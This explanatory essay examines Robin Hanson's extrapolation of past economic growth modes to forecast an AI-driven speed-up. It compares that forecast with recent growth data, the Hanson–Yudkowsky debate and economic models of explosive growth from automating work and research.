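Hanson estimated the next growth rate by dividing industry's doubling time by each past speed-up separately. Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years in his preferred CES fit.

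| If the speed-up matches the shift to | Speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging (from the growth of animal brains) | 152 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 246 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 144 times | 2.3 weeks |

He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The four-term sum, which fits the data almost as well, gives a much less precise estimate. Its industrial term doubles every 15 years and its past speed-ups range from 4 to 270 times, so the next doubling time could be 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years. The one-year and four-year figures come from speed-ups involving the 58-year term, which may not be a real mode.

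He estimated the date by asking when industry would have multiplied output as much as each earlier mode did. The last column of the next table counts only doublings of the industrial part after 2020, when it becomes the larger part.

| If industry lasts through as many doublings as | Four-term sum | CES fit, all output | CES fit, industrial part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 58-year term | 1963 | | |
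| Farming | 2032 | 1976 | 2067 |
| Foraging | 2066 | 1996 | 2075 |
| Animal brains | 2162 | 2072 | 2120 |

Three of these ten dates had already passed when Hanson published them. The other seven are spread over 130 years, so the method narrows down the timing of a possible shift much less than its size.

As an illustration, Hanson supposed that a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first became noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He doubted that such growth could last. Even an economy that doubled only every two years would double twenty times in forty years, and he thought the economy would reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

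### Two slips in the 2008 article

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that the world economy doubles about every 15 years, that a new shift might speed this up 60- to 250-fold, and that output would then double every "week to a month". But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about 22 and 91 days, or roughly three weeks to three months. Starting from a doubling time of 6.3 years instead gives 9 and 38 days, which is close to what he wrote.

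The article's forecast date has the same problem. Hanson counted ten doublings so far in the industrial era and sixteen in the era of brain growth, and concluded that a shift might come around 2075. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take until 2098. Six doublings end in about 2075 only along the CES curve, where each is shorter than the last. So he described current growth with the other model's doubling time but forecast the shift with the CES model.

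The printed article was also more confident than Hanson had intended. He pointed out on his blog that it describes him as expecting a change "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In his last draft, he had written only that such a change "may" come and would be "just as dramatic".

### How much can two or three cases support?

A 95% prediction interval is a standard measure of how precise such an estimate is. The calculation treats the past speed-ups, expressed as powers of two, as random draws from a bell curve whose centre and width are unknown. With all three speed-ups from the CES fit, the interval for the next doubling time runs from three days to eight weeks. Animal brains are not an economy, however, and excluding them leaves only two speed-ups. The interval then runs from under an hour to twelve years, which includes the possibility that growth slows down.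 The estimate's apparent precision therefore depends almost entirely on including animal brains.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that a faster mode will come at all. After *n* successes in *n* trials, the chance of another is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Foraging and farming both gave way to something faster, so the chance that industry will too is three in four. Counting the growth of brains as an earlier mode raises it to four in five.

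But the rule assumes that every mode has the same chance of giving way to a faster one, and the record can't confirm this. All the modes before the fastest one so far ended in a speed-up, and this would be true even if industry were the last mode. The record does show that a long period of steady growth doesn't rule out a large jump, since growth had been steady for six thousand years by 1500, before industry sped it up. Hanson wrote in the article that only fools would confidently expect every pattern to continue, but that it would also be foolish to ignore the patterns.

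### How the fits have done since 2000

Hanson checked how well his models, fitted only to data up to 1900, predicted the twentieth century. The years since 2000 are a stricter test, because he could not have seen them.

World product doubled between 2000 and 2019 in Roodman's figures. Coefficient Giving puts current growth at roughly 3% a year, and six more years at that rate would bring world product to about 2.4 times its 2000 level by 2025. Hanson's data included DeLong's allowance for new goods, of about 0.7 percentage points a year. Adding that allowance raises the figure to about 2.8 times.

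| | Growth of world product, 2000 to 2025 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| CES fit | 3.8 times | 5.3% |
| Steady 15-year doubling | 3.2 times | 4.6% |
| Four-term sum | 3.1 times | 4.5% |
| Estimate, with new goods | 2.8 times | 4.2% |
| Estimate, without new goods | 2.4 times | 3.5% |

The CES curve overshoots by about a third and the sum by about a tenth. As in the earlier test, the model Hanson likes less did better. This matters for the forecast because his doubling times of one to two weeks start from the CES fit's 6.3-year doubling time, a pace the world economy has not approached. The test bears only on the rate from which the next speed-up would start, not on its size.

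### Why Hanson expects machines to replace workers

In the 2008 article, Hanson looked for an innovation large enough to start a new mode by asking what could affect the whole economy at once. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction are each a small part of a rich country's output, so even a very large improvement in one of them would soon bring diminishing returns. Advanced nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of capital in manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of American output. But about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. He concluded that the only permanent shortage is human time and attention.

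Machines have been taking over human work for centuries without causing such a jump. Hanson argues that this is because most tasks complement one another, so doing one better makes the others more valuable. When factories began to mass-produce cars, stable hands lost income, but designers and machinists earned more because more depended on their work. As long as some essential tasks need people, the number of people limits growth.

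If machines could do nearly every important task, he expected three things to change. Manufacturing a worker would take far less time than raising and educating one, which by itself might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing, which has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown. Computers would also improve faster, because more of them would be in use and more money would go into them. None of this requires machines to become more intelligent than people, or to get smarter quickly.

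Hanson thought the best chance of building such machines within a century was to scan a human brain and simulate it cell by cell. Developers have instead advanced AI by training systems on large amounts of data with large amounts of computing power. This does not undermine his economic argument, which depends only on workers that can be copied cheaply.

The argument does not lead to doubling times of weeks, though. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a model Hanson published in 2001, in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40% once machines do most jobs. That ninefold rise would be an enormous change, but output would still take a little over two years to double, roughly 50 to 80 times as long as the doubling time Hanson got by extrapolating from past modes.

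Hanson identified industry by looking for something that was already growing at the new rate before the whole economy did, and this method supports the same conclusion. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms halve the computing an AI system needs every 9 to 16 months. Together these would double the AI work that a dollar buys every 7 to 10 months. That is around twenty times as fast as the world economy doubles, but still more than ten times too slow for a mode whose doubling time is measured in weeks. As Hanson emphasises, most fast-growing quantities also slow down before they can change the economy.

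More recently he has said that the measure he watches is the share of jobs machines can do more cheaply than people. He thinks it's not at all crazy that people might still do some jobs better than machines in 2100. If growth speeds up, he expects the change to show in world growth figures over several years.

### Why Yudkowsky expects the series to break

Yudkowsky doubts that past speed-ups set any limit on the next one, because the human brain's design stayed fixed while people searched for innovations throughout the farming and industrial eras. An AI that redesigned itself would change the design of the mind doing the searching.

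In 2008, Hanson tested this idea with an imaginary company called UberTool, in the first of the posts that he and Yudkowsky later collected. UberTool owns tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep improving them in secret until it can enter most industries at a lower cost than anyone else. Hanson observed that tools often help improve other tools, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. He wrote that no more than three in all of history had been large and lasting enough to change world growth substantially. Yudkowsky replied that "farming" set too low a standard, and that an innovation much larger than farming should have at least as large an effect.

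Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

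Yudkowsky thought that whether a competitor takes over depends on how quickly what it produces becomes part of how it works. In his view, this explained why human brains had taken over. Engelbart's team had not, because better software helped its programmers but did not make them think any better.

AI research is now closer to the case Yudkowsky had in mind, since AI systems do some of the work of designing their successors. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power for experiments and data for training, and that limits on either could slow progress. Factories, power stations and investors have to supply most of that. This makes a jump by one small team, cut off from the rest of the economy, harder to imagine than it was in 2008, though it does not rule out very fast growth.

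### When do growth models predict an explosion?

Economists have turned both men's ideas into models. They usually define explosive growth as more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. At 30%, output would double every 2.6 years, so growth can count as explosive and still be far slower than Hanson's next mode.

In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson argued that growth stopped accelerating because the loop from more output to more people and more ideas broke in rich countries from about 1880. If AI systems could replace workers, an economy could again turn extra output into extra labour, this time by building machines. Davidson makes this conditional on AI greatly speeding up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production and research. In many of the models he reviewed, machines don't have to match people at everything, as long as enough machinery, perhaps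 a very large amount, can do any worker's job.

He thought there was a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time for explosive growth this century, and a more than one-third chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. Multiplying these gives a little over 10%. In the survey of experts he cites, every participant was 90% sure that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year up to 2100, but nobody had asked them about advanced AI.

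Erdil and Besiroglu work out how strong the loop has to be. Suppose output rises by 10% and the economy invests a fixed share of it in machines, AI workers and research. It can then afford 10% more of each. Doubling the machines and workers should double output even with the same designs, so 10% more of both should raise output by 10%. American data suggest that 10% more research eventually improves technology by about 3.2%. Together, these effects raise output by about a further 13%, and the next round will be larger still.

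Without AI workers the loop fades. Machines alone account for about 30% of production in their model, so 10% more of them adds only 3%. Even with the full 3.2% from research, the second round is smaller than the first. The general condition is

*d* + *r* > 1

where *d* is the percentage by which output rises when everything the economy can build increases by 1%, and *r* is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research increases by 1%. With *r* at 0.32, growth accelerates if *d* is above 0.68. Good ideas can keep getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues measured, without preventing this.

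Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy in which technology never improves. Growth can still exceed 30% a year if AI workers are cheap enough to build:

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimated a cost of about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and one guess at how much computing a human brain does. At that cost, saving 20% of output is enough, which is an ordinary rate for a rich country. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, people would have to save everything they produce. But ten years of hardware prices halving every 2.5 years would cut even that higher cost to about $9,400.

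One weakness of this version is that more workers may produce more of the same things. When the human population doubles, twice as many people consume the extra output. But if the added workers aren't human and only people's consumption counts, each person would have to want many times as much of what the economy already makes. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest would multiply output many times without any new technology.

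Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide research into sectors that help one another. For example, better software can speed up chip design, and better chips allow more software research. They call this the technological loop, and add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the tasks in other sectors produces infinite output within six years. No real economy could do that, so the model must stop applying before then. Anton Korinek, one of the four economists behind the model, now leads research at Anthropic. According to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, he warns that growth could explode within three years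 of AI research being fully automated.

Hanson's argument relies mainly on automating production, and Yudkowsky's on automating research. Trammell and Korinek review models of both and find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself. Automating research would speed up this change but may not be enough to cause it. The models thus support Hanson's route more securely than Yudkowsky's.

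All of these models rely on assumptions that go beyond anything economists have observed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that the models let any number of researchers work side by side, so that doubling a billion automated researchers helps as much as doubling ten, when in practice researchers often have to wait for one another's results. This weakens the usual evidence for an explosion, though the article still considers one probable. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* cautions that people who study AI rely too heavily on the kind of growth model associated with Jones, in which ideas get harder to find, because other models also fit the evidence that research effort has had to rise.

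Most of these models also predict a growth rate that keeps rising, as on a hyperbola, until some limit stops it, rather than another growth mode in Hanson's sense.

### How much can a few human tasks hold back?

The most important objection is that growth is limited by the tasks machines do worst. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain with weak links. Computers calculate very fast, but people still have to decide which calculations to do. Machines must take over the vast majority of tasks before growth accelerates, which delays the large gains.

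The CES formula shows how long the delay can be. Suppose that machines do all but a share *f* of tasks, in unlimited quantity and at no cost, and people do the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu use a version of the formula in which, with a middling assumption about how easily one task can stand in for another, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ *f*². This is because people move to the remaining tasks, and how much of those they can do limits output.

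| Tasks automated | Output multiplied by | Extra growth per year since the row above, at one percentage point of tasks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.04 | 2% |
| 50% | 4 | 3% |
| 90% | 100 | 8% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 67% |

Steady automation therefore has modest effects for decades and huge ones at the end. Two people can use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions if one expects most tasks to resist automation for a long time and the other expects the last few to be automated soon. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) discusses a recent model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is largely about how fast it will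 advance, and economic history offers little guidance on that.

The table exaggerates the gains, because real machines cost money and use energy. If AI adds only nine times the human input on each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even when machines do every task. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force.

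Land and energy would limit growth later. By their figures, about a thousand times as much solar energy reaches the Earth as people use, and buildings and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. Output could therefore grow nearly a hundredfold without using land or energy more efficiently. At 30% a year, a hundredfold rise takes less than 18 years, or 6.6 doublings, which is slightly fewer than in any of Hanson's modes. These limits would therefore allow explosive growth, but they could soon end it.

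Governments could also slow the move to a faster mode. The closest precedent Erdil and Besiroglu found is England's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and merchants from exporting machinery. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament had given up the bans by the 1840s. The comparison is imperfect because England was trying to stop other countries from catching up, whereas a government that restricts AI at home has more control over what happens there.

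They also use history to roughly estimate the chance of a new obstacle to faster growth. Since farming began to dominate, the growth rate has risen by about one and a half orders of magnitude and met one major obstacle, when population stopped rising with output. From this, a version of Laplace's rule gives a 40% chance that a new obstacle appears before growth speeds up another tenfold, though they think the true chance is considerably lower. They put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even, several times Davidson's estimate, even though both start from much the same models.

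### What growth figures show so far

Computers show that even very fast improvement in a technology need not speed up growth. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), notes that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth has nevertheless stayed near 2% a year. Weak links easily explain this, because cheaper calculation helps little with work that computers can't do.

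AI may be different because it takes over more kinds of work, including research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up their own research. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by Redwood Research, puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%.

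AI's effect on output is harder to see. American productivity grew faster in 2025, but it is not yet clear whether AI was the cause. In February 2026, DeLong saw no evidence yet that AI was rapidly overturning society (*Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*).

Forecasters disagree most about what will happen if AI keeps improving quickly. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They contrast this with the 10% to 15% suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the 30% or more that the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks is possible within a decade.

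In Hanson's CES fit, industry's full speed is about 11% a year, so Amodei's forecast would mean that the present mode had finally reached full speed. In his four-term sum, where industry grows by 4.6% a year, it would be a real acceleration, though far smaller than the one that came with farming. Growth of 4% to 5% would not be a new mode under either fit.

Other forecasters are more cautious. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project American growth below 2% for the next decade. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 survey of economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public. Only people in the AI industry, who know the technology best but also have the most to gain from optimism, expected growth above 4% a year even if AI progressed rapidly. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists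 and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that technologists and economists stayed far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they differ more in their starting beliefs than in their views on AI.

Better output figures might not settle the question. Trammell's *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* argues that measured output is a poor guide to which of two technological futures would leave people better off. New technology could change life greatly while output grew slowly, or change it little while output grew quickly.

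Today's low growth is also weak evidence about the 2030s. The weak-links formula implies small effects at first whether or not growth explodes later, and in Hanson's 2008 projection there is little warning. If the next shift were as gradual, relative to the new growth rate, as the shift to industry, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change.
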